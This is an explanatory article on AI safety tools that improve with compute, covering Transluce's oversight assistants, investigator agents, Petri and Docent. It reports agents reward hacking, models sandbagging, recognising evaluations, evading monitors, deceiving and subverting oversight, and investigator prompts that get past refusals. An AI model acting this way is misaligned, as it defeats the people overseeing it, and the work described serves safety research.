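# AI research tools that improve with compute and capability, and the risks of relying on them

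## What makes an AI tool more useful as compute and capability grow?

A tool is scalable if its results improve with more compute or a stronger AI model, without more human labour. AI safety researchers build such tools to search a model for faults, to explain what happens inside it and, more recently, to carry out whole research projects. The model being studied is called the target model.

Most of these tools run on language models. A language model is a neural network that developers first train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train further to answer questions and follow instructions. Part of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model's attempts receive scores and training makes the behaviour that scores well more likely. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, using software tools such as a search engine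 or a programming environment. Compute is the amount of computation used to train or run a model. Engineers usually count it in floating-point operations, as a 2026 essay on the economics site Econlib explains. Each operation is a single piece of arithmetic. Capability is how well a model performs tasks in general.

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend, is much harder to score. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". Its researchers and others therefore use benchmarks for particular failures, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Such a benchmark is a proxy measure, which stands in for something researchers care about but cannot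 measure directly. The score can improve even when the thing it stands for does not. Reward hacking means raising the score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, as when a coding agent rewarded for passing tests rewrites the tests.

### The bitter lesson

The idea that tools should take advantage of compute comes from *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by a founder of reinforcement learning (Sutton, 2019). Sutton reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computation eventually outperform methods built on human expertise by a wide margin. He attributes this to the exponential fall in the cost of computation over decades. Researchers tend to plan as if their supply of computation were fixed, which would make expertise one of the few ways to improve performance. But over slightly more time than a typical research project takes, far more computation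 becomes available.

Sutton's first example is chess. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to capture how people understand the game, and they were dismayed when massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The same happened in Go some twenty years later. In speech recognition, it began in the 1970s, when statistical methods that did much more computation beat systems that drew on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Sutton sees the same sequence each time. Researchers build in what they know, which is satisfying and helps in the short term, but then progress levels off. The breakthrough comes from scaling up search (trying many possibilities) and learning (adjusting a system from data or its own play). He singles these two out because they seem able to use any amount of computation.

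*Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that a model with 104 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) learned to structure its reasoning and check its own answers only with a reward that researchers designed by hand. A model with one trillion parameters learned to do both through plain reinforcement learning, without that reward.

Critics reply that the successful methods still rely on human knowledge, which has only moved elsewhere. In *A Better Lesson*, a response to Sutton, the roboticist Brooks pointed to the networks that label images, a celebrated success of learning from data. People designed the front end of those networks to recognise an object wherever it appears in the frame, chose the training regime and labelled the training images. Brooks called it "sleight of hand" to leave this work out of the account. In the chess example, Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov, examined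 roughly 200 million positions per second at its peak, but Nielsen, in notes on Sutton's essay, points out that it judged them by about 8,000 features, many of which came from expert analysis of the game.

The objection is stronger for language models. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, argues that these models work because of the scale of human data and not computation alone. A chess program can generate its own training games by playing itself, but a language model needs text that people have written. By this account, scaling has increased the dependence on human knowledge. Rogers adds that model-generated text does not remove this dependence, since the model that generated it also learned from people. Sutton partly agrees. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, he described language models as a way of using massive computation and also "a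 way of putting in lots of human knowledge", and he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

The historical trend still holds. AlphaZero, a later program, learned chess from the rules alone, without Deep Blue's hand-made features. But given the objection, the question to ask about any supposedly scalable tool is where the human contribution went. In AI research, much of it goes into deciding what to measure. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built AI agents that do research with little direction, and concluded that the bottleneck was shifting from having and testing ideas to designing the evaluations that score them.

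### More search, or a stronger model

A tool can improve with more compute even if the model underneath it stays the same. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a target model ever gives a certain kind of dangerous advice, and an agent writes test conversations to find out. If each attempt has a probability *p* of exposing the fault, and the attempts are independent, the chance that *n* attempts expose it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at one in a thousand, a hundred attempts have about a 10% chance of exposing the fault, a thousand have a 63% chance, and five thousand have a chance of more than 99%. The extra attempts need only more compute, provided that an automatic checker can recognise a success. A person who wrote and read the same five thousand conversations by hand, at five minutes each, would need about ten working weeks, and doubling the search would take ten more weeks or a second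 person.

These figures overstate how well the search works, because a model tends to repeat its own ideas, so its attempts are rarely independent. A developer can also use compute to train the same model, rewarding it for the attempts that worked so that *p* goes up.

The alternative is to keep the tool as it is and run it on a stronger model. If the stronger model succeeds once in a hundred attempts instead of once in a thousand, five hundred attempts produce as many successes, on average, as five thousand did with the weaker model. The stronger model may also find things that the weaker model never would. If the weaker model cannot come up with the right kind of question at all, *p* is zero and no amount of search with that model helps.

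Progress of this kind costs the tool's builders little, since someone else paid to train the new model. It is also less even than a rising benchmark score suggests. The Econlib essay describes a model of "artificial jagged intelligence" by the economist Joshua Gans, in which scale raises average quality while errors persist in places that users find hard to predict. Users mostly see the average quality. An upgraded fault-finding tool may likewise find more faults overall and still miss the most important one.

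The target model usually gets stronger too. In his talk *High-Compute Alignment & Control*, Brown presented the views of a fellow researcher, Stephen McAleer, who thinks small, trustworthy models won't be able to monitor much larger ones for long, because the larger ones will learn to outsmart them. McAleer concludes that alignment techniques must scale with compute, as agents do. Brown disagrees and thinks a weaker monitor may still cope, because monitoring is easier than the task the monitored model performs. How fast a tool has to improve depends a good deal on which of them is right.

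### Applying the lesson to safety

*The Sweet Lesson*, a post for AI safety researchers, argues from Sutton's observation that solutions to AI safety need to improve as compute grows. It lists research programmes that already aim at this. In debate, AI assistants argue against each other, and a longer, deeper debate should give more confidence that the procedure encourages honesty. AI control treats the model as a possible adversary. A red team tries to get harmful actions past the safeguards while a blue team tries to stop it. The longer they play, the more reliable the estimate of how often a scheming model (one that strategically pursues a hidden objective) would succeed in real use. Yoshua Bengio's proposed "Scientist AI" would estimate the probability of catastrophic harm, and its estimate should converge on the correct value as it gets more time to compute.

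A procedure that improves with compute converges towards an ideal limit, and *The Sweet Lesson* argues that this limit must itself be safe. The post therefore divides the work between theory and experiment, an idea it takes from a talk by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. Theorists work out what a procedure would do with unlimited compute and data, under simplifying assumptions. Experimenters check whether those assumptions hold in practice, for instance whether training has settled down. For debate, theorists can study the best strategies in the game, but experiments are still needed to show whether real models trained on the game learn them. For a tool that explains a network's inner workings piece by piece, the difficult question is which behaviour depends on the part still unexplained.

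A reader replying to the post describes how more compute can make a method's results worse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a "reward model" to predict which answers people would prefer, and then train the language model to score well with it. If this training goes far enough, the predicted score keeps rising while the true quality of the answers falls. The reader cites experiments in which a larger reward model narrowed the gap. So it matters which part of the system gets the compute, because more optimisation against a fixed reward model can do harm that a larger one can partly repair.

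*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* draws a different lesson from Sutton. It starts from the idea that some safety problems shrink on their own as models become more capable, and recommends that safety researchers leave those to others and work on the problems that capability does not solve. This advice about which problems to pick is compatible with the earlier reading of Sutton, which is about what a solution should look like.

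The research lab Transluce took up the argument as a founding aim in 2024. Its founders are Jacob Steinhardt, who runs an AI safety group at the University of California, Berkeley, and Sarah Schwettmann. In the letter announcing the lab, they complained that methods for understanding AI systems still relied on a great deal of manual labour, though there was now too much to study by hand. A network's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input, run to megabytes. Its possible behaviours multiply with every possible prompt, and its training data is the size of the internet. They proposed using teams of AI agents to study these systems. They wrote that this puts the lab "on the right side of the bitter lesson", since the systems' scale becomes an advantage when everything the agents find can be used to train better agents.

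*Scalable Oversight and Understanding* (Schwettmann, 2025) describes training specialised agents on large amounts of safety-relevant data so that they keep pace with the systems they examine. The lab does this instead of simply waiting for better general-purpose models.

The founders' other aim in the letter was openness. AI companies have a commercial interest in how their own products are judged, so the founders wanted tools that outsiders could inspect, criticise and use. But openness can make reward hacking harder to prevent. One reader of the letter objected that people will game any measure the lab gives them, and that a lab which ran the tests itself as a service would at least know how many attempts a company had made. The founders' case for public scrutiny is still good, since a published test is easier to trust, but the objection is fair because such a test is also easier to train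 against.

### From tools to automated researchers

Transluce's first releases were tools in the ordinary sense. One searches a target model for a behaviour the user specifies. Transluce's later plan, *Foundation Models for Oversight*, follows this pattern on a larger scale. It describes an assistant that a researcher could ask, for example, when a model "sandbags", or deliberately underperforms. The assistant would turn the question into a small program that gives the model the same tasks with and without a hint that it is being evaluated, and measures the difference in quality. The assistant would then look for the kinds of task that produce a large difference. The researcher could run the program and examine the results. Steinhardt (2026), in *Oversight Foundation Models*, describes the job of such assistants as understanding other models and reporting back in terms people can act on.

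An automated researcher has a broader task than a fault-finding agent. It proposes ideas, runs experiments and reports results with little human direction. Wen and colleagues gave their agents a research problem, a way to obtain scores and some common software, and let them decide the order of work. The agents often performed worse when people prescribed the workflow in advance, which is consistent with Sutton's argument. A fault-finding agent also chooses its next step, so the two kinds of system differ by degree, in how many of the choices a person makes or sees.

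The case for delegating research to AI agents is mostly that it saves researchers time. Wen and colleagues argue that alignment research has more promising directions than people to pursue them, and that working on well-specified problems takes researchers away from the vaguer ones that most need human judgement. Agents can work in parallel, and the ones in their study cost about $22 per agent-hour. These agents did far better than the human baseline on the one problem they attempted, which had a clear score.

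Delegation also makes mistakes more damaging. When a tool gives a wrong answer, the error is in a claim that somebody asked for and can test. An automated researcher chooses the hypotheses, the data, the comparisons and which results to report, and a bad choice at any stage can bias the conclusion without being visible in it. Wen and colleagues put substantial effort into making their tasks resistant to reward hacking, but still caught their agents doing it in ways they had not anticipated. Adding more agents may not help. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* summarises a study in which teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents.

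The findings can also be applied directly to other models. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had autonomously trained models to reduce common alignment failures. An error in such research changes how a model behaves, and people may later use that model.

*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) supports using AI for safety research but doubts that automated researchers will have a period to work on safety before the world depends on agents of similar ability. It argues that AI that can do expert-level research on its own will arrive at about the same time that powerful agents come into wide use, so people will be checking the automated researchers while those agents are already deployed.

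## How are such tools designed?

Steinhardt, the Transluce co-founder, set out a recipe for scalable tools in *Oversight Assistants*, an essay Transluce lists under January 2026, and in a shorter piece on explaining how neural networks work inside. Oversight here means finding out what an AI system does, and why, so that people can correct it. Developers still do this mainly with human labellers and hand-run experiments, sometimes helped by a general chatbot. Steinhardt argues that this approach won't keep up, because errors get harder for people to spot as systems improve, and a general chatbot won't exceed human overseers until general AI exceeds humans, which he thinks is too late. He wants assistants that are superhuman at one job, helping people understand other AI systems.

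### Hard to find, easy to check

Steinhardt starts by choosing tasks whose answers take a long search to find but little work to check. For example, it is hard to construct a situation in which a coding assistant slips malicious code into a user's program, but once someone has done so, others can run it and look at the code. It is also hard to work out which part of a network causes a behaviour, but a researcher can test a proposed cause by altering that part and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Steinhardt thinks AI has progressed rapidly in mathematics and coding because answers in those fields are also much easier to check than to find.

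Checking is easy only once people agree on what they are looking for. Schwettmann points out that even humans struggle to agree on a definition of sycophancy. Transluce's tool Docent, which analyses records of what AI agents did, therefore turns a loose description of a behaviour into a rubric, a detailed procedure for deciding whether the behaviour is present. Experts can comment on the rubric before anyone relies on it.

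A rubric can also be used to train the tool through reinforcement learning. An assistant proposes a prompt, the target model responds, and another language model scores the response against the rubric. That score is the assistant's reward. This works badly at first for rare behaviours, because nearly every attempt scores zero and the assistant has little to learn from. Schwettmann described a smoother score, the "propensity bound", which can improve while the success rate is still zero.

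Transluce's plan for a general oversight model, which Steinhardt wrote in July 2026, extends that score. The assistant proposes pairs of a prompt *x* and a response *y*, and its reward is the average over its proposals of

log P₀(*x*) + log P(*y* | *x*) − log q(*x*, *y*) + λ·J

P₀(*x*) is the probability of the prompt in ordinary text, so the first term favours natural prompts. P(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the target gives this response to this prompt. q is the assistant's probability of proposing the pair, and its term penalises an assistant that keeps proposing the same thing. J is the judge's score, and λ sets its weight.

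The plan includes an invented example in which the assistant looks for prompts that make a target model switch languages spontaneously. Its first idea is to ask for an answer half in English and half in Spanish. The judge gives this a low score because the target is only following instructions. The assistant does better with ordinary questions that quote a Spanish proverb or ask about a Portuguese word, because the target may then switch languages without being asked. Without the probability terms, the assistant could get high scores by inventing bizarre prompts, or responses that the target would almost never produce.

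A tool trained on a score will learn anything that raises it. A reader of Steinhardt's essay suspected that a Transluce model that describes neurons (the individual units of a network) had learned to write descriptions that merely sounded good to a language model. Steinhardt replied that the score measures how well a description predicts the neuron's real activity. But a language model makes that prediction from the description, so the tool can raise its score by writing in a way that suits that model, and he thought this was probably happening. As evidence that it did little harm, he cited a comparison with human-written descriptions. When his team read a sample, the higher-scoring descriptions seemed better.

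### What happened, what could happen, and why

Steinhardt sorts the tasks by the question a person wants answered and the kind of data that could answer it. Internal representations are the patterns of activations that encode information in a network.

| | What happened? | What could happen? | Why did it happen? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Behaviour** | Find patterns in records of an agent's work | Find prompts that produce a given behaviour | Change part of an input and see whether the output changes |
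| **Internal representations** | Describe the inputs that make a neuron active | Find inputs that produce a given internal state | Trace an output back to the internal features behind it |
| **Training data** | Report what a dataset contains | Find training examples that would teach a given behaviour | Trace a behaviour back to the examples that taught it |

Finding out what happened mostly means reading transcripts. Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) examines why one of OpenAI's coding models, GPT-5.1 Codex, scored 6.5 percentage points lower than its predecessor, GPT-5 Codex, on a benchmark of command-line tasks. Transluce ran the benchmark again and found a gap of 11.4 points. It then used its tool Docent to compare runs in which one model failed with runs in which the other succeeded at the same task. In under an hour, Docent found a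 probable cause. The newer model ran out of time in 49% of its runs, against 29% for the older one, and the benchmark's instructions never mentioned a time limit. On tasks where neither model ran out of time, the newer one scored 7 points higher. This doesn't prove that the newer model is better, since those tasks may suit it for other reasons, but it does make the original ranking a poor guide to which model is more capable.

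Finding out what a model could do calls for a search, because the behaviour may never have appeared in any record. Schwettmann describes an investigator agent that played a depressed and anxious user and got Alibaba's model Qwen to advise the user to harm themselves. Such a search shows that a behaviour is possible, but not how often real users would encounter it. Schwettmann treats frequency as a separate measurement, made on real conversations or with simulated users.

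To find out why something happened, a researcher has to intervene. Many models write out a chain of thought, or step-by-step reasoning, before they answer. Transluce's plan includes a test of whether that reasoning leads to the answer or justifies one the model had already reached. The assistant writes other chains of thought that point to a different answer, and the researcher puts them in place of the original. If the model still gives its original answer most of the time, the written reasoning probably didn't produce it. The assistant has to write the alternatives because chains of thought from the target model might all resemble the original.

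Transluce works on all the boxes of the grid at once because progress in one helps with the others. A good description of a neuron helps when a researcher later asks which neurons caused an output, and each newly discovered behaviour is another thing to explain.

### Training on a trillion tokens of experiments

Steinhardt expects oversight to improve quickly because AI systems generate so much data about themselves. One collection of agent records in Docent can contain 400 million tokens (words or parts of words). Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, has about 2.3 million neurons, and researchers can record each neuron's activity across trillions of tokens.

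Transluce's July 2026 plan uses small computer programs to turn this material into training data. Each program runs an experiment on the target model, which may involve prompting it, changing its activations or training it further, and then measures the result. To get about 100,000 programs, Transluce intends to have a language model read about 10,000 machine-learning papers and write about ten experiments from each. Running every program on about 10,000 different inputs would give a billion records, or roughly a trillion tokens. The programs don't have to represent the papers accurately, because the training data is the programs' actual output.

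The assistant then learns to predict parts of these records from other parts. The sandbagging check mentioned earlier shows why this is useful. The program generates 20 examples of a kind of task, and a judge rates the target's answers from 0 to 10. The program then reports whether the average rating is more than 1.5 points lower when the tasks carry a label announcing a safety evaluation. A researcher needs to work backwards, from a large drop to the kinds of task that would have caused it. So the program prints the result before the kind of task, and a model trained to predict what comes next will learn to infer the cause from the result. Transluce hypothesizes that this approach covers every oversight question that anyone can define precisely.

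Transluce writes that such training data "can never be 'wrong'", because it comes from running code. The data accurately records the scores given by the judge in the sandbagging program, but that judge is itself a language model and may have scored badly. Chance can also make a model appear to sandbag. Suppose the rating of an answer to the same task varies between runs with a standard deviation of two points. With 20 tasks, the difference between the two averages then has a standard deviation of about 0.63, and a model that never sandbags will show a drop of more than 1.5 points just under 1% of the time. An assistant that tries thousands of kinds of task will find dozens of such drops.

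The plan also notes a weakness in the inputs. When the assistant infers the cause of a result, it relies on how common each input was in training. If those inputs were unnatural, its guesses about causes will be too, and adding more inputs of the same kind does not help.

### A form that people can inspect

An assistant could learn a great deal about a target model and still be useless to the people it works for, because its knowledge is stored in billions of numbers. Steinhardt's shorter piece addresses this problem. In interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, some researchers concentrate on methods that solve a measurable safety problem now, while others want a complete account of the network from the bottom up. Steinhardt proposes giving an assistant a measurable task that it cannot do well without understanding the network, such as predicting the network's behaviour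 from its activations, and making it pass what it knows through a narrow channel that people can read.

In Transluce's Predictive Concept Decoders, one part of the system reduces the activations to a short list of concepts, and another part must answer questions from that list alone. Steinhardt values the short list only because people can inspect it, and he would accept other forms, such as logical formulas that show how concepts combine. In the later plan, the program takes the place of the list. A user who asks a question should receive the program, an explanation of why it captures the question, the proposed inputs and the records of the runs. The user can then rerun the code or disagree with it, for instance by objecting that a 1.5-point drop is too small to call sandbagging.

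A narrow channel limits how much the assistant can pass on, but people may still misunderstand what it does pass on. For example, a concept labeled "medical advice" might also carry information about the user's age. Steinhardt therefore proposes judging the whole system by whether people who have worked with the assistant can correctly answer questions about the target model.

An early experiment gave some support to this kind of test. In Anthropic's 2022 paper *Measuring progress on scalable oversight for large language models*, people chatted with an unreliable AI assistant while answering exam questions from many subjects and, under time pressure, questions about long texts. They did substantially better than the assistant alone and better than they did unaided.

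Later work suggests that result is less general than it seemed. *Confirmation bias* (2026) reanalyses earlier studies that seemed to show simple methods of this kind working, and finds that the human evaluators probably did well in part because they knew things the models did not. That advantage shrinks as models learn more. The questions in Steinhardt's test would be about the target model's behaviour, which people initially know little about, so the 2022 result is weak evidence of how well they would do. Steinhardt suggests that another language model could stand in for the human during training. This would make the test practical to use in training, but the assistant would then be learning to inform a model, and someone would still have to check that people end up with correct beliefs.

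### What the checker's mistakes cost

All of this relies on the check being right, and even a small error rate can make most of the flagged cases false. The search described earlier, which finds a real fault once in 1,000 attempts, should find five faults on average over 5,000 attempts, and at least one with a probability of 99.3%. If the checker recognises every real fault but also wrongly passes 0.5% of the other attempts, it will flag about 25 false alarms (0.5% of 4,995) along with the five real faults, so only about one flagged case in six is real.

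Doubling the search to 10,000 attempts gives ten real faults and about 50 false alarms, which is still one in six. If the developer instead cuts the checker's error rate to 0.05%, the original search produces only two or three false alarms and about two in three flagged cases are real. In general, with *p* for the chance that an attempt exposes a real fault and *f* for the chance that the checker wrongly passes an attempt that does not, the share of flagged cases that are real is

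*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

In this formula, the share of candidates that are real does not depend on the number of attempts. More compute produces more candidates, but raising that share requires a better checker or a searcher with a higher *p*.

The problem gets worse for rare faults, which are the main reason to run a very large search. If a fault turns up once in 100,000 attempts, a search of 500,000 attempts should again find five. At an error rate of 0.5%, those five would be hidden among about 2,500 false alarms. At five minutes each, a person can read 30 flagged cases in two and a half hours, but 2,500 would take about five working weeks, so the tool would need more human labour to work.

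Developers can add a second check. In Transluce's invented example, a judge that needs little compute scores the assistant's drafts, and a stronger model judges only the final answer. If the second judge rejected nine in ten of the false alarms, two or three of the 25 would remain. But the second check helps only to the extent that the two judges make different mistakes, so it adds little if the same kind of response misleads both.

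False alarms do even more harm when the checker is also used for training. In the first example, five of every six rewards would go to false alarms, so reinforcement learning would mostly teach the assistant to produce false alarms that the checker accepts. With more training, the tool could flag more cases and so look better, even as the share that were real faults dropped well below one in six.

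The example gives every attempt the same chance of success, but in real searches that chance varies enormously between prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates, for each query, the probability that it produces an unwanted behaviour such as help with dangerous chemical synthesis. The highest probability in a sample rises predictably as the sample grows, so a developer can test a limited number of queries and forecast the highest probability among up to a thousand times as many. This saves a lot of searching, but the developer still needs a reliable way to recognise the behaviour.

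### Can oversight be separated from general capability?

Steinhardt bases his recipe on the claim that AI abilities have grown fastest where data is plentiful, as in code and mathematics. If oversight data is plentiful too, a developer should be able to train an excellent overseer without first building an excellent general model. His main evidence is the model that describes neurons. Transluce trained it from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and it outperformed GPT-4, a general model from OpenAI that was probably at least ten times larger. An earlier version of the bias paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), gives some support by citing many cases in which feedback from a small, specialised verifier improved a strong language model in some respect.

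The comparison with GPT-4 shows that special training can make up for a model's smaller size on a narrow task. It does not show whether the larger model would do better still with the same training. If it would, general capability continues to matter, and whoever has the strongest general model can also build the strongest overseer.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* suggests that capability does matter. It treats oversight as a game between an overseer and the system it oversees, and gives each an Elo score, the rating that chess players use to predict who will win. A model's score stays flat while the model is too weak to play, then rises in a straight line with its general capability, and flattens again once it has mastered the task. A summary by the same authors, also titled *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, describes four such games between a weaker "Guard" and a stronger "Houdini".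 Special training might give an overseer a higher score than its general capability predicts, so these results don't refute Steinhardt. But they imply that a target model gets better at escaping oversight as its general capability grows, so an overseer with a fixed advantage from special training would eventually lose that advantage.

Transluce's work has moved towards larger models. The July 2026 plan begins with assistants of 1 to 8 billion parameters and goes up to about 100 billion. By September, Steinhardt was presenting results from assistants with up to 1.1 trillion. The plan also relies on general models to support the assistant. Claude writes the test tasks and the experiment programs, and general models serve as judges. So Steinhardt's original claim holds in a weaker form. Specialised data can make an overseer much better than a general model of the same size, and sometimes better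 than a much larger one. But the overseer still depends a good deal on general models, and Transluce evidently expects larger models to work better.

Steinhardt hopes that separating the two skills would let many groups build good oversight without racing to build the strongest AI, and without the conflict of interest of a company judging its own product. But an assistant with a trillion parameters is out of reach for most such groups. They also need access to the target, because the reward formula requires the target's own probabilities for its responses, and many of the experiments involve reading its activations or retraining it. Outsiders have this access if the model's weights are public, but otherwise they depend on the developer.

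Independence from AI companies also depends partly on funding. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that in 2025 the lab received 32% of its revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted personal donations. The lab received nothing directly from AI developers, and it refuses funding that would give the funder editorial control.

### Answers nobody can check, and targets that resist

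A reader of the essay asked what happens when the answer is no longer easy to check. For example, a model might cheat on a programming task in a way that fools expert programmers, or quietly underperform at safety research, where nobody knows how good the work should have been. Steinhardt replied that complicated properties should break down into simpler concepts that people can verify. An assistant that understood each concept and how they fit together could then follow reasoning that nobody can check directly.

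Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) give reasons to doubt this in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*. They argue that alignment research is full of tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement errs systematically. The accompanying post considers breaking such tasks into easier pieces, but finds that existing methods have no good way to combine evidence whose parts depend on one another. For example, suppose that ten checks each have a one-in-ten chance of wrongly passing a bad piece of work. All ten will pass it once in ten billion cases if their errors are independent, but once in ten if a single shared blind spot causes all the errors. Steinhardt's reply would need a way to tell which situation a researcher is in, and he does not offer one.

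*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress in limited settings on protocols for supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors, but no documented case of a leading AI company using one in production.

The same reader worried about training a target model against the tools that inspect it. If a tool flags an unwanted concept in the model's activations and training penalises the model for it, the model may learn to keep the concept in a form the tool can't detect. The reader thought it might be safer to train against behaviours that investigator agents discover, and safer still to use the tools to find and repair faulty training tasks. Steinhardt mostly agreed. He also questioned whether rewarding and punishing outputs is the right way to align models at all, and would rather learn how training data shapes behaviour and then change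 the data.

Researchers are already studying the use of lie detectors in training. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses a lie detector to flag suspicious responses when training data is labelled. The paper calls this a promising defence against models that learn to deceive because the training signal is only a proxy measure. However, a model could instead learn to write deceptive responses that the detector misses.

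Finally, the reader said that the essay seemed to assume that the target model would cooperate. A model that becomes generally more capable could learn to deceive its overseer, even one that grades outputs better than any human. Steinhardt hoped that a sufficiently powerful overseer would catch this. He was also not very worried about the overseer itself scheming, because overseers can be much smaller than the leading models and so are less likely to develop strange properties. That argument is weaker for an assistant with 1.1 trillion parameters.

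The reader suggested using the tools only for audits and keeping them out of training. The target would then learn less about how to evade them, but the tools would also be less useful to the developer. The target may still recognise that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) examines the activations of 15 models with between 0.27 and 70 billion parameters, and finds that larger models separate tests from real use more clearly, along a regular curve. This does not mean that the models act on the distinction. If a model did, the sandbagging check could fail, because it compares tasks that carry a safety label with the same tasks without one. A model that recognised both as tests could underperform on both, leaving no gap for the check to detect.

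## Can AI agents find another model's hidden faults?

AI agents are already good at finding a fault when a researcher tells them what to look for, but much worse when they know only that something may be wrong. Investigator agents do the first kind of search by writing prompts that make a target model show a specified behaviour. Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, turns a short instruction into a test conversation and scores the result. Transluce's Docent helps a person ask questions about large collections of transcripts, the records of what agents wrote and did.

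| Tool | Input | Checker | Output | What more compute buys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Investigator agent** | A piece of text, or a rubric that describes a behaviour | The target's probability of producing the text, or a judge model's score | Prompts that produce the behaviour | More attempts, and training that makes each attempt likelier to succeed |
| **Petri** | A short instruction that describes a scenario | A judge model that scores the conversation | Scored transcripts | More scenarios and repeats, with more than one auditor and judge |
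| **Docent** | A collection of transcripts and a question | A judge model with a rubric that a person has refined | A report, or a count of how often a behaviour occurs | More transcripts read in full |

### Training a model to search

It is hard to guess which prompt would make a model give a particular response, but easy to give the model a prompt and record its response. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) therefore ran a target model on a large set of prompts, then trained a second model, the investigator, to predict each prompt from the response. One experiment used a million prompt-response pairs. The investigator and its main target were both versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

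After this first stage, the investigator writes prompts on the right subject, but they often fail to produce the intended response. Next, it writes several prompts for each response. The researchers compare how probable each prompt makes that response, then train the investigator to favour the better prompt of each pair. They tested it on 50 requests that a model should refuse, using the most promising of 25 prompts for each, and the success rate rose from 42% to 98%. The training score depended on whether the target began its answer by agreeing, which it can do without writing anything harmful, so the researchers added a judge model to check the rest of the answer.

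Prompts developed against the small Llama model also worked 98% of the time on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, but no more than 28% of the time on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

An investigator trained this way tends to settle on one trick, such as getting the target to repeat the text. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the training several times and penalised prompts that investigators from earlier rounds would have written, the same idea as the repetition penalty in Transluce's later formula. Together, the investigators from all rounds still succeeded 98% of the time on the harmful requests, with far more varied prompts.

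No single piece of text captures a behaviour such as spreading misconceptions, so the investigator works in two steps. It writes a response that would satisfy a rubric, then looks for a prompt that would produce that response. Going straight from the rubric to a prompt worked much worse. With 25 attempts per rubric, the investigators got the target to support a common misconception in 85% of cases and to show an abnormal behaviour from a psychiatric manual in 81%. Using 75 attempts, from three rounds of training, raised the misconception figure to 93%.

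Too many rounds of the second training stage made the results sharply worse, and repeating the whole procedure helped little after the first few times. Even an investigator with one billion parameters learned to get past the safeguards of the 8-billion-parameter target.

### When the behaviour almost never occurs

For very rare behaviours, Transluce's later work, *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (2025), rewards the investigator with the propensity bound mentioned earlier. Schwettmann explains that the researchers sample responses from a separate "proposal model" instead of waiting for the target to produce them. In the simplest case, every response from the proposal model shows the behaviour. Then, for a prompt *x*,

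log P(behaviour | *x*) ≥ average of [log P(*y* | *x*) − log q(*y* | *x*)]

The average is over responses *y* from the proposal model. P is the target's probability of giving a response, and q is the proposal model's. Suppose the target would give a certain harmful reply once in a trillion times after one prompt and once in a billion after another. Ordinary sampling would almost certainly miss the reply in both cases, so both prompts would score zero. Other things being equal, the bound is higher for the second prompt, so training can move towards prompts like it. Transluce's summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* describes agents trained by reinforcement learning to write realistic prompts of this kind for Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models.

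Finding one example of a fault doesn't show what the fault usually looks like. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) measured how much compute it takes to get representative examples. They drew 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts from a model with 0.8 billion parameters, then used a text pattern to pick out the responses that showed a behaviour, such as using profanity or switching to Chinese. This gave them genuine examples of behaviours with probabilities from about one in ten down to one in 100,000. They then tested whether methods that use less compute could produce examples that were realistic and as varied as the genuine ones.

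Giving the model an instruction or altering its activations took little compute, but the examples stopped improving much after about 100,000 uses of the model. Results from training the model on genuine examples kept improving and caught up after about a million uses, but each genuine example of the rarest behaviours takes about 100,000 attempts to find. Almost all the more elaborate training methods from earlier work did worse with the same compute. More compute therefore produces better examples, but mostly through the brute-force sampling that these methods were supposed to avoid. A graded signal might work better than the yes or no that the methods received for each response, though Xun and colleagues point out that someone would have to design one carefully for each behaviour.

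### Petri stages a conversation

Some faults appear only after several turns, or when a model has tools and something to gain. Petri starts from a "seed instruction", such as a request for a scenario where the target model discovers fraud at the company it works for. An auditor model then sets up the scenario. According to Anthropic, the auditor can write the target's background instructions, send it messages, invent tools and supply their results. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. Finally, a judge model scores the transcript for qualities such as deception. In the first release, Anthropic applied 111 seeds to 14 leading models and found deception, cooperation with misuse and attempts to subvert oversight.

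Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used 181 seeds. Two auditor models each ran every seed, which gave 362 transcripts per target, and three judge models scored each transcript. Running and scoring the conversations needs only compute, but people still have to think up scenarios for new seeds, read the resulting transcripts and revise the instructions when the auditor misunderstands them. Running more conversations is therefore far easier than widening the range of faults Petri looks for.

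The choice of seeds also affects the scores. A set of seeds with many opportunities to deceive will produce more deception, so the scores are mainly useful for comparing models on the same set. In the 2026 comparison, xAI's Grok 4 stood out for taking actions nobody had requested and then misrepresenting them when the auditor asked about them.

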